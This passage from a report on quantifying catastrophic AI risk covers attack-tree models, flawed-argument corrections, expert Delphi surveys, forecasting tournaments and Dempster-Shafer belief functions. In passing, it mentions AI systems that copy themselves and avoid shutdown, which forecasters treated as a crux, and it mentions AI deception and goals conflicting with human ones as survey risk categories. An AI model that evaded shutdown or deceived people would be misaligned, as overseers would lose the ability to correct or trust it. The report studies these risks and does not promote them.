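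The participants broadly agreed that the field needs several models. Two models may give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, which may be all an official needs. But models that share a mistaken assumption will also agree, so agreement is most informative when different teams have built the models on different assumptions.

### Missing pathways

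A tree can include only the routes to disaster that somebody has thought of. The workshop paper therefore suggests that many current models give lower bounds. This is true only if their estimates for the routes they include are not too high.

The standard way to handle this problem in a Bayesian network is to add a "leak" term, which stands for all causes outside the model. If the modelled routes have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year and the analyst allows 2% for everything else, the total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models omit some routes, but set the leak to zero for simplicity. Any other value would have been hard to defend, because there are no data on causes nobody has identified.

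New kinds of attack cause a related difficulty. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If none do so today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero, so the analyst has to estimate the new risk from scratch.

A model that leaves out some routes to catastrophe can still help an official find the weakest step in a known attack. Using it to declare an AI system safe would be a mistake, because the danger may lie in one of the missing routes.

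### When the model is wrong

A model may include every relevant route and still be wrong about how one of them works. In 1954 the designers of the US nuclear test Castle Bravo predicted an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. The bomb yielded 15 megatons because their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, one of its ingredients. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

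Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this case to argue that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The disaster can happen in a world where A is true or in one where it is false, so its probability is P(X and A) + P(X and not A). Writing each term as a conditional probability gives:

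P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A risk report gives only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a million, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster is 1% if it is flawed. The case where the argument is sound adds almost exactly one in a million to the overall probability, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and about 91% of it comes from the possible flaw.

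The chance of a flaw can be partly estimated from evidence. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals give. They divide possible flaws into a wrong theory, a wrong model derived from the theory, and a mistake in the calculation. Small chances of error add up in a long argument. One safety analysis of a US particle collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion a year. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. Physicists ran the collider for five years before two researchers found a gap in that argument, though their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

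The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and it strongly affects the answer. The table keeps the reported risk at one in a million.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total if 1 in 1,000 such arguments is flawed | Total if 1 in 100 is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 in a million | 11 in a million |
| 1% | 11 in a million | 101 in a million |
| 10% | 101 in a million | 1,001 in a million |

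An activity can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. The first column should therefore give the risk an analyst would assign using only the other available evidence.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a report gives an extremely low probability, almost any alternative is higher, so an unknown flaw is more likely to mean that the report understates the risk than that it overstates it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a legal paper from 2017, applies their point to physics experiments and mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the argument for such a figure had only a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster were then only one in a billion, the flaw would add 10⁻¹⁸ to the risk, which is 10²² times as large as 10⁻⁴⁰.

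Another objection is that the correction would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for it to do so, and that failing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out.

Analysts can reduce the chance of a flaw by finding a second argument that does not rely on the first. If each of two independent arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Arguments from two teams are not independent if the teams use the same theory or data. Ord and colleagues also recommend testing whether a model correctly predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, and asking a separate team to argue that the danger is real.

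Current models of AI risk are far more likely to be seriously wrong than the arguments in these examples, and their estimates are usually much higher than one in a million. Correcting for a possible error can therefore raise or lower an estimate. Suppose there is an even chance that the attack tree's figure of 0.01 disasters a year comes from a wrong model. If the expected number would be 0.001 in that case, the corrected figure is 0.0055. If it would be 0.1, the corrected figure is 0.055. The analyst has to judge what the expected number would be if the model is wrong, because the tree cannot provide it.

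## Asking experts for a probability

An analyst who cannot get a probability from records or a model can ask people who know the subject. Their answers are easy to distort. A famous expert can sway the rest of the group, and two people may give different figures only because they understood the question differently. In structured elicitation, the organisers reduce these distortions by deciding in advance what to ask, how much each person sees of the others' answers, and how to combine the results.

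### How analysts collect and score judgements

In a Delphi study, experts fill in a questionnaire separately and explain their answers. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and each expert may revise. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, and sharing reasons clears up disagreements that came from misreading a question. But the procedure doesn't test whether the answers are right, so a panel can converge on a mistake.

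Organisers can also give more weight to experts who do well on a test. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the best-known version of this method. Experts answer calibration questions to which the organisers know the answers, such as how many firms reported ransomware in a past year, by giving ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the answers. An expert whose ranges contain only 10 is overconfident and gets little weight. Experts also get more weight for giving narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the true values with very wide ones.

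Suppose the better-calibrated of two experts puts a risk at 1% and the other puts it at 10%. A plain average is 5.5%, but giving the better-calibrated expert 90% of the weight lowers it to 1.9%. Weighting experts this way assumes that skill on the test carries over to the real question. That assumption is reasonable for next year's ransomware losses but much harder to defend for an event without precedent.

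A forecasting tournament scores people on events whose outcomes become known. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they actually believe.

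### What 272 experts expected by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years.

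In the "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody takes new measures against AI risks, the panel's average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The average was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, which are forms of misuse, and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, which could do harm through either misuse or loss of control. It was about 17% for AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the category closest to loss of control.

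These figures cannot be added together, because the categories overlap and one catastrophe might set off another. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could belong to two categories. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one of the catastrophes would happen.

The experts also considered a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations. The averages for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%. The average for competition between AI developers fell further, from 16.6% to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

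Officials cannot reliably judge the benefit of spending from these falls. The experts saw only a one-sentence description of the mitigations, so each may have imagined a different set of policies, and they were not asked what any of them would cost. The size of a fall also depends partly on the starting estimate, since a higher risk has more room to fall.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and that specialists who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than those who don't. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through other participants, 20% completed the survey. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, from 15.1% to 27.5%, shows how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, but it doesn't account for errors that such experts share.

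### A scale that mixes deaths and dollars

In this study, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage on a similar scale to something without a price, such as democracy or privacy. US agencies value each death averted at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, which would put the threshold for deaths at $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

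The scale can even rank harms in the wrong order. A disaster that killed 900,000 people would equal a loss of $9 trillion at the same rate, but its death toll makes it only "severe", while a $100 billion loss with no deaths is on the border of "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm.

Ordinary crime could come close to the financial threshold. The threshold was first set at $10 billion, then raised after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. In the earlier worked example, the highest figure for fraud losses caused by AI was $21.2 billion a year, or $106 billion over five years. An expert who added up losses this way could have called fraud catastrophic.

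When experts gave the probabilities behind the 21% average for weapons and cyberattacks, some may have been thinking of a pandemic and others of expensive damage to computer networks. The published average does not separate the two, so it is not a 21% chance of an attack that kills a million people.

### Tournaments about the end of the century

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies methods of prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on questions that resolve within about two years. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that participants could earn bonuses for persuasive reasons and for correctly predicting one another's forecasts, because forecasts about 2100 cannot be scored for decades.

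*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world's population below 1 million or its annual output below $1 trillion.

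The studies asked about different events, so their numbers need their definitions beside them.

| Study | Event | Deadline | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 2030 | 21.0% (mean) |
| Tournament, 2022 | At least 800 million deaths, from any cause | 2100 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 9% (medians) |
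| Tournament, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% (medians) |
| Follow-up, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse caused by AI | 2100 | Concerned 20%, sceptical 0.12% (medians, at the end) |

The Delphi panel's 21% and the tournament experts' 20% are probabilities of different events. The tournament's event requires 800 times as many deaths and had 78 years to happen instead of five. For AI catastrophes by 2030, Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments gave between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the panel's 21%. The tournaments' stricter threshold explains part of that gap, and a difference in the people asked may explain some of the rest.

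The wording of a question can affect estimates as much as the choice of people does. In a separate public survey by FRI, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in a million", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee thought tournament participants were probably less affected, because they were used to probabilities or had already formed a view.

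### What discussion changed

The tournament changed few minds, even among its most active participants. The follow-up tested whether more time would change more minds. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the concerned group's median was 25% and the sceptics' was 0.10%, a 250-fold difference. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, still about 167-fold apart. Persuasion accounted for little of even this change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of the model GPT-4.

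Discussion did help the groups find out where they disagreed. Each could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Both thought it very likely that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100 (median probabilities of 88% and 90%), but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction.

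The groups also looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their estimates. In one of FRI's illustrations, a sceptic starts at 1% and gives an event a 20% chance. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if not, it falls to 0.41%. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. FRI calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

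The gap was much smaller for a longer period and a wider set of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives very unhappy. Some sceptics also considered a 1% risk of catastrophe high. The two groups may therefore agree that the danger deserves attention, even though their estimates for the shorter period differed by a factor of 167.

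### The case against using these probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such figures. They consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which has never happened, by extrapolating from thousands of smaller impacts with well-tested physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop.

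Narayanan and Kapoor object to relying on a forecaster's track record. They argue that someone who predicts elections well has shown no skill at predicting alien landings, and that human extinction from AI is just as far from anything forecasters have practised on. They add that ordinary scoring barely penalises exaggerated estimates of rare events. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier penalty of 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a million gets almost none. A 60% forecast on a single ordinary question gets a penalty of 0.36 if the event doesn't happen, 3,600 times the penalty for the 1% forecast.

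In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take on the order of a trillion questions to reliably identify the better forecaster by Brier score.

This result depends on mixing rare events with common ones. An analyst could instead collect only the forecasts of 1%. If none of 300 independent events given a 1% chance happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because a true rate of 1% would produce that outcome only about 5% of the time. So exaggeration is easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But checking forecasts of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events, and accurate forecasts of those events would still not show skill at judging AI.

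Their other objections concern bias and legitimacy. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers, and contact with like-minded colleagues may strengthen that belief. Paying forecasters to predict one another's answers could also reward them for repeating published medians. If a government restricts what people may do with AI, it owes them a reason they can examine, and a guessed probability does not give them one.

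### The forecasters' reply

Forecasters answer that everyone who recommends a policy is already making a forecast. Calling a risk "negligible" implies a probability but doesn't state it, which makes it hard to check. A number also lets people see how much an estimate changes with new evidence. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the combined forecast of an invasion before 2023 on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade.

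Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that example, because they grant that forecasting works for geopolitics, where events have rough precedents and quick outcomes. It is harder to answer a reader who commented below their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure the essay is right that limits on AI development are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of possible risks and do good even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asks that policies also do good if the risk is high.

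The critique is a good reason for an official not to treat 3% or 0.38% as a measurement, but it doesn't justify using zero, which would be an estimate with even less support. The forecasters' reply defends stating probabilities but doesn't show that any particular one is right.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, while the experts had given 8.6%. Across four such measures, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the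 experts 24.6%.

Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if anyone's estimates deserved credence, forecasting specialists' did. These results do not support that preference on AI. Both groups expected faster progress than occurred in clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so the error on AI was not part of a general bias towards expecting slow change. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

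Later AI forecasters made the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

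Forecasts over a single year have sometimes done better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used in its risk models, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

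*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now forecast ordinary questions at least as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which a team of ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. An official can therefore get a good forecast of next year's fraud losses cheaply. It is not known how far this skill extends to unusual questions.

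### Why good forecasts of progress are not enough

If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, the forecast has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI arrives) × P(catastrophe, if it arrives)

In the follow-up study, the groups' disagreement depended little on whether powerful AI would arrive. Dividing each group's final estimate by its probability of powerful AI by 2100 gives about 23% for the concerned group (0.20 / 0.88) and 0.13% for the sceptics (0.0012 / 0.90). These figures are rough because the medians come from separate questions. But if the sceptics became certain that powerful AI would arrive and changed nothing else, their estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

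Fast progress could also make catastrophe more likely once powerful AI exists, by leaving less time to prepare. Sceptics whose low estimates relied on slow progress should therefore raise them, though they have no track record from which to judge by how much. AI's effects on society have grown more slowly than its abilities. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large change in employment or economic output by late 2026.

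FRI compared forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's settled questions with their beliefs about long-term risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero. So far, the most accurate forecasters do not lean towards either high or low estimates of existential risk.

### Two averages of the same experts

Combining forecasts usually helps. In the tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's. But when experts disagree widely about a small probability, the combined estimate can depend more on the type of average used than on which experts were asked.

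Suppose one expert says 25% and another says 0.1%, which were the starting medians of the two groups. The arithmetic mean of these figures is 12.6%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1.6%. The choice of average alone makes the combined estimate about eight times higher or lower.

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the higher figure. If the sceptic lowered their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the arithmetic mean would barely move, from 12.55% to 12.50%, while the geometric mean would fall tenfold, to 0.16%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts said. The geometric mean is also inconsistent. It gives a 1.6% chance that the catastrophe happens and, when applied to the experts' chances that it does not (75% and 99.9%), an 86.6% chance that it does not, but the two results should add up to 100%. Analysts avoid this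 by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. Converted back to a probability, the result for these two experts is 1.8%.

The arithmetic mean is the right choice for an expected loss if one of the two experts is correct and the analyst thinks each is equally likely to be right. Averaging the odds makes more sense if both have seen much the same evidence and each is wrong by some random factor. In the dispute over AI, the experts hold different views of how the world works, which favours the arithmetic mean, but giving those views equal weight is also a judgement.

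The Delphi study reported arithmetic means. A mean of 21% could come from ten experts who all said 21%, or from eight who said 5% and two who said 85%, in which case the median would be 5%. An official therefore needs to see the individual answers. Even those do not show whether a low figure is based on evidence of safety or on a lack of evidence. For this reason, Lohn's brief for CSET recommends alternatives to a single probability, including a pair of measures called Belief and Plausibility.

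## Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn wants analysts to report evidence and ignorance separately using Dempster-Shafer theory, which represents ignorance with its own number. The statistician Arthur Dempster began the theory in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book.

### Belief and Plausibility

An observer has seen three of the six faces on Lohn's die, one with a star and two blank. Belief is how far the evidence supports a claim. Only one face certainly has a star, so the Belief in a star on the next roll is 1/6. The three unseen faces might also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star, which is how far the evidence leaves the claim open, is 4/6. Someone who judged by the three seen faces alone would put the probability at 1/3.

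Lohn writes such an assessment as a triplet (C, N, I), where C is the evidence for the claim, N is the evidence against it, and I is ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N, which equals C + I. The die's triplet is (1/6, 2/6, 3/6). Dempster (2007) labels the same three numbers "for", "against" and "don't know" in *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*.

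Ordinary probability has no separate number for ignorance, so a 30% chance that a claim is true implies a 70% chance that it is false. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) gives the example of a failed machine with three suspect components. An expert gives component A a 0.3 chance of being the cause and knows nothing about B and C. A common convention treats unknown causes as equally likely, which would give B and C 0.35 each, although the expert has no evidence for that split. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the analyst can assign the remaining 0.7 to "B or C" without dividing it. B then has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 0.7.

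In general, the analyst spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of outcomes. If m(S) is the weight on a set S, then for any claim A:

Belief(A) = the sum of m(S) over all sets S that lie wholly inside A

Plausibility(A) = the sum of m(S) over all sets S that overlap A

If every weight sits on a single outcome, the two sums are equal and the theory reduces to ordinary probability.

### Equal evidence behind a 250-fold gap

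Lohn converts a triplet to a probability by leaving out the ignorance and dividing the evidence for the claim by all the evidence, p = C/(C + N). For the die, this gives 1/3. Very different triplets can give the same probability. An expert with the triplet (0.25, 0.75, 0) and an expert with (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) would both say 25%, but the Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 for the first and 0.997 for the second.

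Lohn uses this to reinterpret the dispute between the concerned and sceptical forecasters, whose median estimates started at 25% and 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The triplets below would produce those figures.

| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

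If these were their real views, the groups would agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it. Research into reasons to expect safety would then do more to settle the dispute than further argument about the danger.

Nobody asked the forecasters for triplets, so the table shows only what is mathematically possible. Lohn thinks the forecasters' reasons suggest a more ordinary disagreement, with a high C for the concerned group and a high N for the sceptics.

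### Combining two experts

Lohn uses the example of two courtroom witnesses to explain how to combine evidence. One is 80% reliable and accuses the Colonel; the other is 75% reliable and accuses the Professor. An unreliable witness provides no information, so the missing 20% and 25% count as ignorance, not as evidence of innocence. The chance that only the Colonel's accuser is reliable is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, the chance that only the Professor's accuser is reliable is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and the chance that neither is reliable is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The remaining 0.60 is the chance that both are reliable, which is impossible if there was only one killer. Dempster's rule drops the impossible case and scales up the others until they add to 1. This gives a Belief of 0.5 in the Colonel's guilt and 0.375 in the Professor's, with 0.125 left as ignorance.

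The same procedure works for two experts on AI. Suppose one assigns a 15% probability to catastrophe, the other assigns 20%, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe. Their triplets are then (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.20, 0.80, 0).

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Under Dempster's rule the analyst divides 0.03 by 1 − 0.29, and both Belief and Plausibility come to 0.042. Under Ronald Yager's rule the analyst instead counts the conflict as ignorance. The combined triplet is then (0.03, 0.68, 0.29), with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

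Sentz and Ferson consider Dempster's rule defensible when the sources are reliable and the conflict between them is small or irrelevant to the decision. As relevant conflict grows, they lean towards Yager's rule because its result still shows the disagreement. If that result is mostly ignorance, they advise asking whether to combine the sources at all.

The choice of rule often matters less than what the experts meant. Lohn also works out two other cases. In the first, the two experts have no evidence against catastrophe, and the rest of their answer is ignorance. In the second, the analyst trusts each expert only 30% and moves the other 70% of the weight to ignorance.

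| Meaning of "15%" and "20%" | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| The rest is evidence against, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The rest is evidence against, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

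Belief in catastrophe varies about tenfold in this table, although the two experts stated the same percentages in every row. An analyst who has only those percentages can't tell which row applies.

### Experts who have read the same papers

Both rules assume independent sources. Denœux (2007) explains in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* that the general idea is not to count any piece of evidence twice, and notes that Dempster's original paper already excluded people with overlapping experience.

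Suppose ten experts have read the same alarming paper and each reports (0.2, 0, 0.8). Under Dempster's rule, their combined ignorance is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11, so Belief in catastrophe rises to about 0.89, even though the ten experts together know no more than any one of them. Experts on AI risk read much of the same research and often discuss it with one another, so any panel of them is in serious danger of counting the same evidence repeatedly.

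Denœux devised a "cautious" rule for overlapping evidence. Combining identical triplets under this rule returns the same triplet, so the ten experts would stay at 0.2. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which for two equally weighted experts means taking the geometric mean of each number in their triplets and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For the experts with 30% reliability, it gives (0.052, 0.248, 0.7), which lies between their separate assessments, whereas Dempster's rule gave a Belief higher than either expert's own. If the experts do have separate evidence, these methods give it too little weight, since two independent warnings should count for more than one.

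### Testing the conversion to a probability

An expected loss requires a probability, so an official with a triplet has to convert it. One way is the formula C/(C + N). Denœux describes a common alternative for decisions, which splits the ignorance evenly among the outcomes it covers. With two outcomes, the probability is C + I/2. For the die, that is 1/6 + 3/12 = 5/12, compared with 1/3 under the first formula.

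The difference is much larger for the two groups of forecasters. Splitting ignorance evenly gives 25% for the sceptics' triplet and 50% for the concerned group's, so the gap shrinks from 250-fold to twofold. With this split, the groups could still hold equal Belief and give their original answers of 0.1% and 25%, for example with (0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001) and (0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499). But the sceptics would then have to be almost certain that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn's sceptics can admit to being half ignorant and still say 0.1% only under the formula that leaves ignorance out.

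That formula is also unstable when evidence is scarce. The triplet (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) gives 25%, while (0.003, 0.001, 0.996) gives 75%, so moving 0.002 of the weight triples the answer. The even split gives 49.9% and 50.1% for the same triplets, but its answer depends on how the analyst lists the outcomes. Someone wholly ignorant would give catastrophe 1/2 if the list were "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 2/3 if it were "extinction", "lesser catastrophe" and "no catastrophe".

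Combining experts' estimates raises a similar problem. If the triplets assign nothing to ignorance, Dempster's rule combines estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, as Bayes' rule does with an even starting chance. Both estimates count as evidence against catastrophe because they are below 50%. But suppose both experts started from 1% and raised their estimates because of separate discoveries. Each discovery is evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' rule puts the combined probability at about 81%. An analyst should ask experts where they started before combining their estimates.

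### Zadeh's paradox

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1984. Two doctors examine a patient. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Every other pair of diagnoses conflicts, so Dempster's rule discards those pairs and divides 0.0001 by the total that remains, which is also 0.0001. The resulting Belief in a tumour is 1, although both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

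Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, question the step that discards the conflict and rescales the rest. Yager's rule omits that step, but its result is hardly better here. It assigns 0.9999 to ignorance, which makes the Plausibility of a tumour 1 and loses the doctors' agreement that a tumour is unlikely.

Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that the fault lay in how Zadeh had modelled the doctors. Each doctor gives one disease a probability of zero, and the calculation assumes that both are perfectly reliable. *Zadeh Example*, a worked example for the R package dst, assumes only that at least one doctor is right. The Belief in a tumour is then 0.0001 and its Plausibility about 0.02. Lowering each doctor's reliability to 90% also removes the paradox. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion about 47% each and a tumour 1%.

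Haenni's reply is convincing, and ordinary probability has the same weakness, because if one expert gives an outcome zero probability, multiplying rules it out whatever the other experts say. But the reply requires the analyst to decide how far to trust each expert before combining their judgments. For AI catastrophe, there is no record on which to base that decision.

### Pearl's criticism

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), Judea Pearl raises an objection that better modelling doesn't remove. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will toss a coin to guess which, with heads for ham and tails for turkey, and Paul wins $1,000 if the guess is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50%, but his Belief in winning is 0, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the sandwich is unknown. If Paul learns which sandwich it is, his Belief rises to 1/2 either way,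 because one side of the coin then guarantees a win.

So Paul knows in advance that either answer will raise the Belief to 1/2, although neither changes the chance of winning. Someone who made decisions by Belief would pay for this useless information. Pearl explains that Belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. An engineer repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely it is that someone can prove it. Likewise, an official dividing a budget between risks needs to know how likely each harm is.

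Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that Belief and Plausibility offer a rich language for describing evidence. In the next sentence, Pearl adds that the methods for combining evidence can't use this richness, and that simpler methods based on ordinary probability compete with them.

Supporters of the theory also disagree about what its numbers mean. *Understanding Evidential Reasoning* (Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat, 1992) answered the theory's critics by interpreting the numbers as ranges of possible probabilities. Dempster rejects the idea that an unknown true probability lies between the two bounds. Lohn holds that the numbers sometimes bound a probability but may not after an analyst has combined the judgments of conflicting experts.

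### Lohn's own limits

Lohn concedes that the rules can produce strange and varied results and that no rule is always the right one. Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, so officials should distrust experts' figures for them as much as they distrust experts' probabilities. Only a series of catastrophes could show whether these figures are more or less accurate than probabilities. They might be less accurate because analysts have had more practice with probabilities, or more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the claim itself.

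Most of these objections don't apply to Lohn's main recommendation, because it needs no combination rule. Officials should keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. From the answers, they could tell whether a forecast of 0.1% comes from evidence against the catastrophe or from a lack of evidence for it, but not how much to spend.

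### Sets of probabilities

The main rival to Dempster-Shafer theory is imprecise probability, in which the analyst keeps every probability that the evidence allows. The die could have one, two, three or four stars, so the chance of a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. When new evidence arrives, the analyst updates each of these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If a fourth face turns out to be blank, that leaves 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

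Kyburg showed in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating* that sets of probabilities can represent everything that Belief and Plausibility can. Pearl gives a case that sets of probabilities can represent but Belief and Plausibility cannot. Exactly one of three possible events will happen, and the analyst knows only that none has a probability above 1/2. To express this with Belief and Plausibility, the analyst would have to put a weight of 1/2 on each of the three pairs of events, which would exceed the allowed total of 1.

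Sets of probabilities also avoid the sandwich problem. Every probability in Paul's set is 50% before the answer and 50% after it.

### When new evidence widens the range

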